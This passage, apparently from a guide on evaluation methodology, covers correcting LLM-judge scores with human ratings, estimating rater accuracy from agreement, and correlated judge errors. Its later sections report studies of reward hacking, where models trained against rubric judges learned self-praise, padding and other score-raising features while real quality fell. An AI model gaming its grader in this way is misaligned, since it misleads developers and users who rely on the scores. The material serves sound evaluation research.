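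### When systems share a calibration set

Rating a new sample for every system is expensive, but a grader's sensitivity and specificity can differ between systems, so estimating them once and using them for all systems can produce misleading comparisons. For example, the panel rated the two versions of the chatbot equally good, but the grader preferred long answers, which version A wrote more often. Correcting both versions' scores with the same estimates would still favor version A.

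| | Version A | Version B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel's pass rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Grader's pass rate | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Grader's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 | – |
| Grader's specificity | 0.63 | 0.88 | – |
| Corrected with combined error rates | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

A correction that uses the same error rates for both versions divides the gap between their scores by J. This can't change which version is ahead, so it can't remove the grader's bias toward A. It widens the false gap from 16 points to 25.

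Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers, so Fiedler could check each estimate against the true result. On the biology questions, Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows estimates of this difference using two LLM judges, with 95% intervals in brackets.

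| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | 0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |

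Both judges wrongly put Qwen ahead, and the shared correction made Qwen's false lead about two to three times as large. The judges could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4. For Qwen's answers, J was 0.38 and 0.53, respectively. Dividing each judge's raw difference by its J for Qwen's answers reproduces the shared corrections, which suggests the shared calibration set consisted of Qwen's answers.

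PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead was almost three times too large. Fiedler treats this as another sign that poor judges make every estimate doubtful. Another possible cause is that Gemma happened to do unusually well on the questions in the calibration set. When a judge is poor, PPI++ gives its scores little weight and relies mostly on the labelled answers, so a chance result in that set would inflate the estimated lead.

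Fiedler recommends comparing J across systems before sharing a calibration set between them. On the biology questions, the difference in J was −0.29 with one judge and −0.35 with the other, and both intervals were well away from zero. But this check can miss a serious problem. On the mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero.

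The check would also fail for the two chatbot versions. J is 0.58 for version A and 0.73 for version B, but with only 100 rated answers each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to 0.06, which includes zero. J could also be identical for two systems with very different error rates if the grader were lenient towards one and strict towards the other, so it is better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Either check requires rated answers from every system, so sharing a calibration set saves little rating work until the developer has shown that the grader's error rates are stable.

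In Fiedler's simulations, shared calibration moved the estimated gap between the two systems further from the truth when J was 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other. The corrected gap's interval also contained the true gap less often than the raw gap's interval did. PPI++ with separate calibration stayed accurate.

Fiedler calculates intervals with the bootstrap, which doesn't need a separate formula for each method. The developer draws new samples from the rated and unrated answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the estimate each time. The middle 95% of these estimates form the interval. When two systems answered the same questions, the developer should sample by question to keep both answers together.

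### What to report

Official guidance covers only part of how to correct grader scores with human ratings. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency, invited comments until March 31 on a draft, AI 800-2, which includes practices for analysing and reporting results. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide that builds on the draft and still links to its first version. The guide tells evaluators to check LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample and to report uncertainty. It names prediction-powered inference as a way to improve reliability, though the method corrects only the average score.

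The guide also asks evaluators to keep the judge's logs and to record model versions, providers and settings. These records matter for any correction because a provider may change the model, and the developer then has to run the new version on the calibration set. Fiedler notes that this doesn't require new human ratings.

NIST's *New Report* (2026) introduces a companion document, AI 800-3, under which evaluators should state whether an accuracy figure describes a fixed set of questions or the wider range of similar questions. A corrected pass rate needs an interval in both cases, because even when the claim covers only the 2,000 answers that the grader scored, people have rated few or none of them.

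Fiedler gives the most specific advice on corrected scores. A report should state whether the scores are raw or corrected, which method the developer used, how large the calibration set was and whether systems shared it. It should give sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and say which sources of uncertainty the main interval includes. If J is low or differs between systems, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result. The same data can give system X a score anywhere from 0.60 to 0.69 depending on the method, so choosing the method before seeing any results removes a considerable temptation.

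For the system with 200 randomly chosen rated answers, a short report could read as follows:

> We estimate that the panel would pass 60% of this chatbot's answers (95% interval: 55% to 65%). An LLM judge scored 2,200 answers and passed 64%. Three people rated a random sample of 200, and we used their majority vote. Against that vote, the judge's sensitivity was 0.90 (0.83 to 0.94) and its specificity was 0.75 (0.65 to 0.83). We chose the estimation method, PPI++, before collecting the ratings. The interval accounts for uncertainty from sampling the questions and the rated answers, but not for mistakes by the panel.

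## Estimating accuracy when the panel may be wrong

All the corrections for a grader's errors treat the panel's majority vote as the truth, so they can't detect the panel's own mistakes. Spencer addressed the same problem with juries by showing how to estimate their accuracy from how often they agree with judges, without assuming the judge's verdict is correct.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two raters label answers pass or fail, each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

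agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving this for *p* gives

accuracy = ½(1 ± √(2 × agreement − 1))

The table uses the plus sign.

| | Agreement | Estimated accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge and jury, 2000–2001 trials | 77% | 87% |
| Judge and jury, 1950s trials | 80% | 89% |
| Grader and panel, running example | 84% | 91% |

The minus sign gives an accuracy of 9% for the running example. Two raters who were each right only 9% of the time would also agree on 84% of the answers, because they would usually be wrong together. Spencer takes the larger solution, which assumes that the raters do better than chance. That assumption is usually safe, but it may not be for a set of trick questions that most people get wrong.

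A cruder limit on accuracy doesn't require the grader's and panel's errors to be independent. The grader and the panel disagree on 32 of the 200 answers, and one of them must be wrong each time. The less accurate of the two therefore made at least 16 mistakes, so its accuracy is at most 92%. Spencer (2007), in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, gives this limit as (1 + agreement) / 2. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies similar logic to pairs of LLM judges. If a developer needs two judges that are each at least 95% accurate, agreement below 90% proves that at least one of them falls short, though higher agreement doesn't prove that either is accurate enough.

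### Shared mistakes

The 91% depends on how many of the 168 agreements were shared mistakes. If the grader and the panel are equally accurate, each is right on 16 of the 32 disagreements and on every agreement that isn't a shared mistake, which is 184 answers minus the number of shared mistakes. If their errors were independent, they would share only one or two mistakes, and each would be 91% accurate. With 15 shared mistakes, each would be right on 169 of the 200 answers, or 85%. The labels would look the same in both cases, so agreement alone can't show how many mistakes are shared.

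Spencer's formula allows for this with a term γ, the agreement beyond what independent errors would produce:

accuracy = ½(1 + √(2 × (agreement − γ) − 1))

An excess of 0.10 in the running example gives ½(1 + √0.48) = 0.85, which corresponds to the 15 shared mistakes.

Some excess agreement arises because the same items are hard for both raters. Suppose both are always right on half of the answers, and each is right 80% of the time on the other half. They agree on 84% of the answers overall, which would imply 91% accuracy if their errors were independent, but their actual accuracy is 90%. Evidence that misleads both raters can cause a larger overestimate. Spencer notes that γ could also be negative, for example if juries noticed what the judge wanted and did the opposite, but he considers this exceptional.

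The two raters may also differ in accuracy. If one is ten points more accurate than the other and their errors are independent, 84% agreement implies accuracies of about 97% and 87%. Spencer thinks judges are probably more accurate than juries, because they know the law better and may see evidence that the jury doesn't, so he treats his 87% estimate for juries in the 2000–2001 trials as optimistic. A developer who doesn't know whether the grader or the panel is more accurate can treat 91% as a ceiling for the less accurate one, as long as their errors aren't negatively related.

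### Estimating error rates without correct labels

An accuracy estimate doesn't show whether a rater tends to pass bad answers or fail good ones. Two raters' pass/fail labels form a four-cell table with only three independent proportions, too few to estimate the five unknowns: the share of good answers and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Latent-class models, which treat the correct label as an unobserved class, use more data and more assumptions to estimate them.

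Siu Hui and Stephen Walter's 1980 model uses two groups of items, which provide six proportions. These are enough to estimate six unknowns: the share of good answers in each group and the two raters' sensitivities and specificities. Spencer lists two conditions, that each rater's error rates are the same in both groups and that the share of good answers differs between them. The raters' errors must also be independent once the correct label is fixed.

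These conditions are hard to meet together. A developer might use the two chatbot versions in the running example as groups, but the panel passed 60% of each, and the grader's measured error rates differed between them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can also differ from one AI agent to another.

Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair applied the model to burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and judges only 1%. They also estimated that judges never convicted an innocent person, but with a standard error of 40 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so this estimate tells us almost nothing about how often judges convicted innocent people. It is so imprecise partly because the model estimated that 92% of burglary defendants and 81%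 of car-theft defendants were guilty, which left few innocent defendants to base it on.

A third rater removes the need for groups. Three raters can give eight patterns of pass/fail labels, and because the proportions of those patterns sum to one, seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of good answers and two error rates for each rater. The usual method comes from a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. The method starts with rough error rates and uses them to estimate the probability that each answer is good. It then recalculates the error rates from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

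Suppose the current estimates are that 60% of answers are good and that each of three raters passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Two raters pass an answer and the third fails it. The probability of this pattern is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.049 for a good answer and 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.013 for a bad one, so the answer is good with probability 0.79. In the next step it counts as 0.79 of a good answer and 0.21 of a bad one.

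Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If two of the three raters tend to make the same mistakes, the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are right and lowers its estimate of the third rater's accuracy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds terms for judges that tend to vote together, but those terms also have to be estimated from the same votes.

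Running one judge several times is a poor substitute for more raters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models these repeated ratings and requires that the judge pass good answers more often than bad ones. A majority vote also requires the judge to be right more than half the time on both kinds of answer. The smallest model in the study accepted 79% of wrong answers on one benchmark. If its errors were independent from run to run, the majority of three runs would accept 88% of them.

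### Wrongful convictions and acquittals

For the 2000–2001 trials, Spencer used the judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence instead of groups of trials. He modeled 271 trials, assuming that the judge's and the jury's verdicts are independent given the defendant's true status and both ratings. The table shows the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Jury | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
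| Correct verdicts | 83% (3) | 88% (4) |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 25% (7) | 37% (9) |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 14% (3) | 2% (2) |
| Convictions that were wrong | 10% (3) | 13% (5) |
| Wrongful convictions per 100 trials | 7.1 (2.4) | 10.5 (3.7) |
| Wrongful acquittals per 100 trials | 9.8 (2.8) | 1.3 (1.4) |

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By these estimates, juries wrongly acquitted about 1.4 people for each one they wrongly convicted, while judges wrongly acquitted about 0.1.

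The estimates are sensitive to the choice of trials and model. Leaving out five trials in which the jury convicted despite calling the evidence weak lowers the estimated share of innocent defendants whom juries convicted from 25% to 17%. A simpler version of the model, which fits the data worse, gives an estimate of 6%. If judges and juries made the same mistakes on misleading evidence, the true error rates would probably be higher than the estimates.

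It is also unclear what the latent class represents. Spencer wants it to mean that the defendant committed the crime, but judges and juries should acquit a guilty person if the proof is weak. The model finds whatever division best explains the pattern of agreement, and that division may reflect a mixture of guilt and strong evidence. With a grader and a panel, the model could separate fluent answers from clumsy ones instead of correct answers from incorrect ones.

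### LLM judges that make the same mistakes

LLM judges can be a cheap source of the extra raters that latent-class models need, but adding more of them provides little evidence if they make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and lowered the scores of more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions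 the judge had missed.

The effect on a panel of judges can be expressed as a number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

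The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, their majority vote would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%.

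Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on the same kinds of task.

Newer models are more accurate, but they still share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared groups of judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

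| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges from different companies had an effective number of barely more than one independent judge. They were still the best group here, so a high effective number is no reason to prefer weak judges. The mixed group did better on a set of safety comparisons, though, scoring 71.3% against the frontier group's 68.0%.

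Spencer's formula would overrate judges like these. Two judges that are each 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56, agree on 93.5% of items. From that agreement, the formula gives an accuracy of 97%, which implies an error rate of 3% when the true rate is 8%. The excess agreement is 0.08, close to the 0.10 tried in the running example.

Shared errors also undermine significance tests that treat every vote as independent. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether a group of ten judges favoured one set of answers. In up to 28% of the samples, the result was significant only if the test counted every vote separately. Counting each pair once avoids the problem.

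A different kind of judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built to make decisions repeated many of the errors of ordinary LLM judges, and that the judges agreed with one another more than with human labels. Agreement among LLM judges can also hide a real dispute among human raters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Thai bar examiners read one unsettled marking rule in two ways. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 scored in or near the range of the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading.

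### When the grader is better than the panel

Omar and colleagues had correct labels for one of their data sets, and people matched those labels 94% of the time on average. Nine of 45 combinations of LLM and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and the researchers' test accepted eight of these nine and none of the others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined the causes of disagreements between human and model labels. People had misread the material in 19% of the cases, and the model in 17%.

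If a developer knows the panel's error rates, it is possible to work out the grader's. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the method, which assumes that the grader and the panel make independent errors. Suppose the panel passes 90% of good answers and 15% of bad ones. The grader passed 128 answers in the running example, of which the panel passed 108 and failed 20. If *x* of the 128 are good and *y* are bad, then

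0.90*x* + 0.15*y* = 108

0.10*x* + 0.85*y* = 20

so *x* is 118.4 and *y* is 9.6. Doing the same for the 72 answers that the grader failed gives its sensitivity and specificity. The table repeats the calculation for three possible panels.

| Panel's sensitivity | Panel's specificity | Panel's accuracy | Grader's sensitivity | Grader's specificity | Grader's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
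| 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 84% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 93% | 0.95 | 0.81 | 89% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 88% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 94% |

The same 200 pairs of labels could therefore come from a grader that is worse than the panel or from one that is better. If the grader and the panel make the same mistakes, the calculation overestimates the grader's accuracy because it counts those mistakes as correct verdicts.

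### Finding out who was right

Items with known answers can reveal the panel's errors, including those the grader shares. Examples are mathematics problems with proven solutions, programs that a test suite can check, and answers with a planted fault. Suppose the panel and the grader each get 15 of 100 such items wrong, including seven that both get wrong. They agree on 84 items, but would agree on 74.5 on average if their errors were independent. The excess is about 0.10 as a proportion, and if the other answers are similar, the accuracy estimate for the running example should be 85% rather than 91%.

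Hossain and colleagues recommend about 100 trusted labels for measuring the accuracy and shared errors of LLM judges, and for choosing how to combine their votes. Measuring the errors seems more useful than looking for a cleverer voting rule. When the researchers used such labels to pick a rule for eight sets of factual claims, they chose a plain majority every time. Estimates from 100 labels are imprecise, since eight errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate from about 4% to 15%.

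When there is no answer key, experts can review the disagreements, ideally with more time and better sources than the panel had. If they side with the panel on 18 of the 32 disagreements and with the grader on 14, the grader appears to have made 18 mistakes, for an accuracy of 91%. But this review can't find mistakes that the grader and the panel share. If the experts also check a random 40 of the 168 agreements and find three shared mistakes, there are probably about 13 in total, and the grader's estimated accuracy falls to 85%. Because the sample is so small, the number of shared mistakes could be anywhere from about four to 33.

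The experts should work blind, like the panel. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a blind review to compare a judge called JEV with GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer who couldn't see the benchmark's labels checked the items that at least one judge had apparently got wrong, plus a sample that both had apparently got right. On JudgeBench, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of 69 disagreements and with JEV on one. On two tasks, the benchmark's labels had understated GPT-6 Astra's lead by 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points.

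Experts can't review every answer, so *JuryProbe* (2026) selects only some of a judge panel's verdicts to check against evidence. It focuses on accepted claims where the judges are at high risk of having missed the same factual error.

Later events sometimes show who was right, as when a forecast comes true or fails, a program crashes in use, or a laboratory test confirms a diagnosis. Spencer suggests including cases whose correct verdict will later become known, but warns that such cases are unusual. DNA evidence, for instance, can settle only some kinds of crime. In the 2000–2001 court study, privacy rules prevented researchers from following up the trials to look for overturned verdicts. A developer can avoid that problem by storing each answer with its ratings and matching outcomes to them later.

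Outcomes are also missing for any answer that nobody used. If the developer releases only the answers that the grader passes, later events can reveal bad answers that it let through but not good ones that it blocked. Releasing a small random share of the blocked answers would allow an estimate of how many were good, provided that a bad one would do little harm.

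## When systems are optimised against the grader

An agreement rate measures how often the grader and the panel agree on the kind of answers the panel rated. If the developer then uses the grader to improve the system, the answers change in whatever way raises the grader's score.

Suppose the developer in the running example trains the chatbot to produce answers that the LLM judge passes. The judge and the panel then both rate 200 new answers.

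| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader passes | 64% | 90% |
| Panel passes | 60% | 70% |
| Agreement | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.23 |

The chatbot did improve, because the panel's pass rate rose by ten points. But the judge's grades show an improvement of 26 points, and the judge passes 46 of the 60 answers that the panel failed. The judge did not change, but training cut the number of bad answers it catches from 60 to 14 and raised the number it misses from 20 to 46.

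Correcting the score with the old error rates makes the estimate less accurate. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.65 = 1.00, which would mean that every answer is good.

The same thing can happen without any training. A developer might generate ten answers to each question and show users the one with the highest score, or keep rewording the chatbot's instructions until its scores rise.

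### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government relies on them for control. The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A grader's score is a measurable proxy for the quality the developer cares about. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving that quality, or while lowering it.

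Two faults can let a system raise its score without giving better answers. The grader can misapply the rubric, for example by crediting an answer for a side-effect warning it doesn't contain. Or the rubric can leave out part of what makes an answer good, for example by requiring the warning but not penalising invented facts. A more careful grader fixes only the first fault, and so does a human panel that uses the same rubric.

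A rubric can omit a necessary criterion or state one too vaguely, and *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. An answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks under a rubric that checks only the capital. Another rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition must contain, so a wrong one passes.

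### Why picking the best answer favours bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = quality + bias + noise

Bias is whatever the judge consistently rewards other than quality, such as length or a confident tone. Noise is random variation from one grading to the next.

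Suppose quality, bias and noise vary independently across the possible answers to a question, following bell curves with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 respectively. The score then has a variance of 2 and a correlation with quality of 0.71. The table shows the average result when the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer.

| Answers to choose from | Gain in score | From quality | From bias | From noise |
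| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Each component's share of the gain equals its share of the variance, so only half of the gain in score reflects better quality. Grading the chosen answers again would remove the part due to noise, but not the part due to bias. Selection also weakens the correlation between score and quality among the chosen answers, from 0.71 to 0.51 when each is chosen from ten.

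Quality still rises in this example, however many answers the developer chooses from. It can fall if the features the grader rewards most appear in bad answers. Suppose one answer in 100 has a feature that adds more to the score than any real difference in quality, and the panel would fail every such answer. A random validation set of 200 would contain two of them on average, and none 13% of the time, so they could hardly affect the agreement rate. But if the developer picks the highest-scoring of ten answers, the chosen answer will have the feature about 10% of the time. With 100 answers, this rises to 63%, and with 300, to 95%.

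Reinforcement learning applies this kind of selection repeatedly. The model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A feature too rare to show up in the validation set can therefore become common.

### From essays to reward models

Critics of automated essay scoring made this objection long before LLM judges existed. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) recounts writing scholar Les Perelman's 2013 argument that students could game the engines by using long words and linking words such as "however", and by avoiding sentence fragments and sentences that begin with "and". Students can do all of this without improving their arguments. Perelman and a group of students later wrote a program called BABEL, which turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense, and scoring engines gave its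 essays high marks.

Automated essay-scoring systems have had both of the faults that allow reward hacking. Aull cites ETS researchers who acknowledged that these systems did not explicitly evaluate whether an essay's reasoning was valid or its information accurate, so the scores left out part of the essay's quality. The systems also measured some qualities poorly, for instance by treating rare words as a sign of good vocabulary whether or not the words made sense together.

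In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, in place of human raters. They trained other reward models to imitate it and optimised answers against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the fixed model's score for the answers rose and then fell. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall when the reward came from an LLM judge with a rubric.

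### Biases planted on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which part of an ordinary judge's score is bias, so Wang and colleagues added a known bias. One LLM judge scored each answer with a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature: certain words, a phrase of good wishes, praise of itself or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the combined score. They tested each feature on a set of instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

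Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the model probably produced the feature too rarely to learn that it raised the reward. The table gives the training step at which hacking began and the odds ratio between the feature and success early in training. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Task | Feature | Early odds ratio | Start of hacking |
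| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both tasks, the model began exploiting a grader bias sooner when the feature the grader favoured tended to accompany good answers. There were only six runs, but the pattern makes sense because training that rewards good answers also makes the features that come with them more common. This complicates validation because the grader and the panel would at first agree on answers with such a feature.

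Training with a planted bias could leave a model worse than it was before training. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Other LLM-judged tests can miss such damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM compares answers, the model that learned self-praise from the instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's evaluator favoured some of the same traits that were rewarded in training.

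### Judges that gave credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges without planted biases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, in others. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers from successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), but their grades did not influence training.

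On answers written before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the three reference models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92% of both. When the weak judge supplied the reward, the score it gave kept rising almost to the end of training, but the reference score on medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. When the stronger judge supplied the reward, its score stayed close to the reference score.

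The researchers also looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three reference models rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The increase may overstate how much more the model was exploiting the weak judge, because once real progress slows, random changes in the judge's verdicts make up more of the new credits and raise the share of wrong ones. The gap between the training and reference scores is firmer evidence of exploitation.

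The judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed things the answers didn't state, or accepted points that were on topic but weren't the ones required. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

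*Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3-8B with rewards from GPT-4o-mini and tested it on benchmarks that were not part of training. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the test answers every 20 steps. Sonnet cost 20 times as much per word, which is why developers rarely use such a judge for training. On the harder part of HealthBench, Qwen3-8B's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell by about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

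A judge that is always ten points too strict would lower the whole curve but couldn't make it turn downwards. The turn could still be misleading if Sonnet judged the style of the later answers more strictly. The answers give some evidence against this. Late in training without dropout, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

### Rubrics that mostly reward additions

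A judge that applies the rubric well can still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical model from the stronger judge's run with the base model it was trained from. The three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged without them. The table shows their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

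| | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In science, the model trained with the stronger judge came closest to matching its base model but won only 37.6% of the comparisons without rubrics.

The rubrics are a likely cause of the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and met more of the criteria for what to include, but slightly fewer of those for what to avoid. In HealthBench's own rubrics, physicians gave more weight to avoiding faults (22.5%), and there the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points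 instead of 1.02. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the missing penalties caused the decline.

The judges without rubrics also had a built-in preference. Their instructions were to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This is a sensible way to judge medical advice, but it is in effect a rubric, and it penalises what training had encouraged. Patients or doctors might weigh completeness differently.

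*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics that LLMs had written. Each of the 150 tasks required a conclusion that the supplied evidence couldn't support, so an honest answer had to say so. Another model read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. A rubric counted as exploited if this answer made unsupported claims and still scored at least as high as an honest one. This happened on 8% to 26% of the tasks, depending on which of 11 models had written the rubric.

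One task required the probability that a drug prevents a disease, although the evidence included no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%". An answer giving this figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. Such failures are avoidable, because rubrics based on a list of what could be concluded from the evidence were never exploited on the 45 hardest tasks.

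### Checking the stronger judge

All these experiments use other models to measure a model's decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues also compared their judges with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 pass/fail labels in each field. They measured agreement by averaging the F1 scores for the two labels, where 100 is perfect.

| | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
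| GPT-OSS-120B, stronger training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Three reference models | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

The weak judge was only four to six points behind the stronger one, yet it wrongly gave credit about seven times as often during training. A developer choosing a judge from this table might reasonably have picked the cheaper one. Because the stronger training judge matched the experts about as well as the reference models did, the case for trusting the reference models over it rests on their general ability and their agreement with one another. The experts had rated answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the table doesn't show how well any of the judges would match people on the trained model's answers.

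Two members of Wang and colleagues' team rated answers from 24 training steps, and the judge without the planted bias differed from their scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the raters knew what the experiment was about and used the judge's own rubric, so the check couldn't detect anything the rubric omitted.

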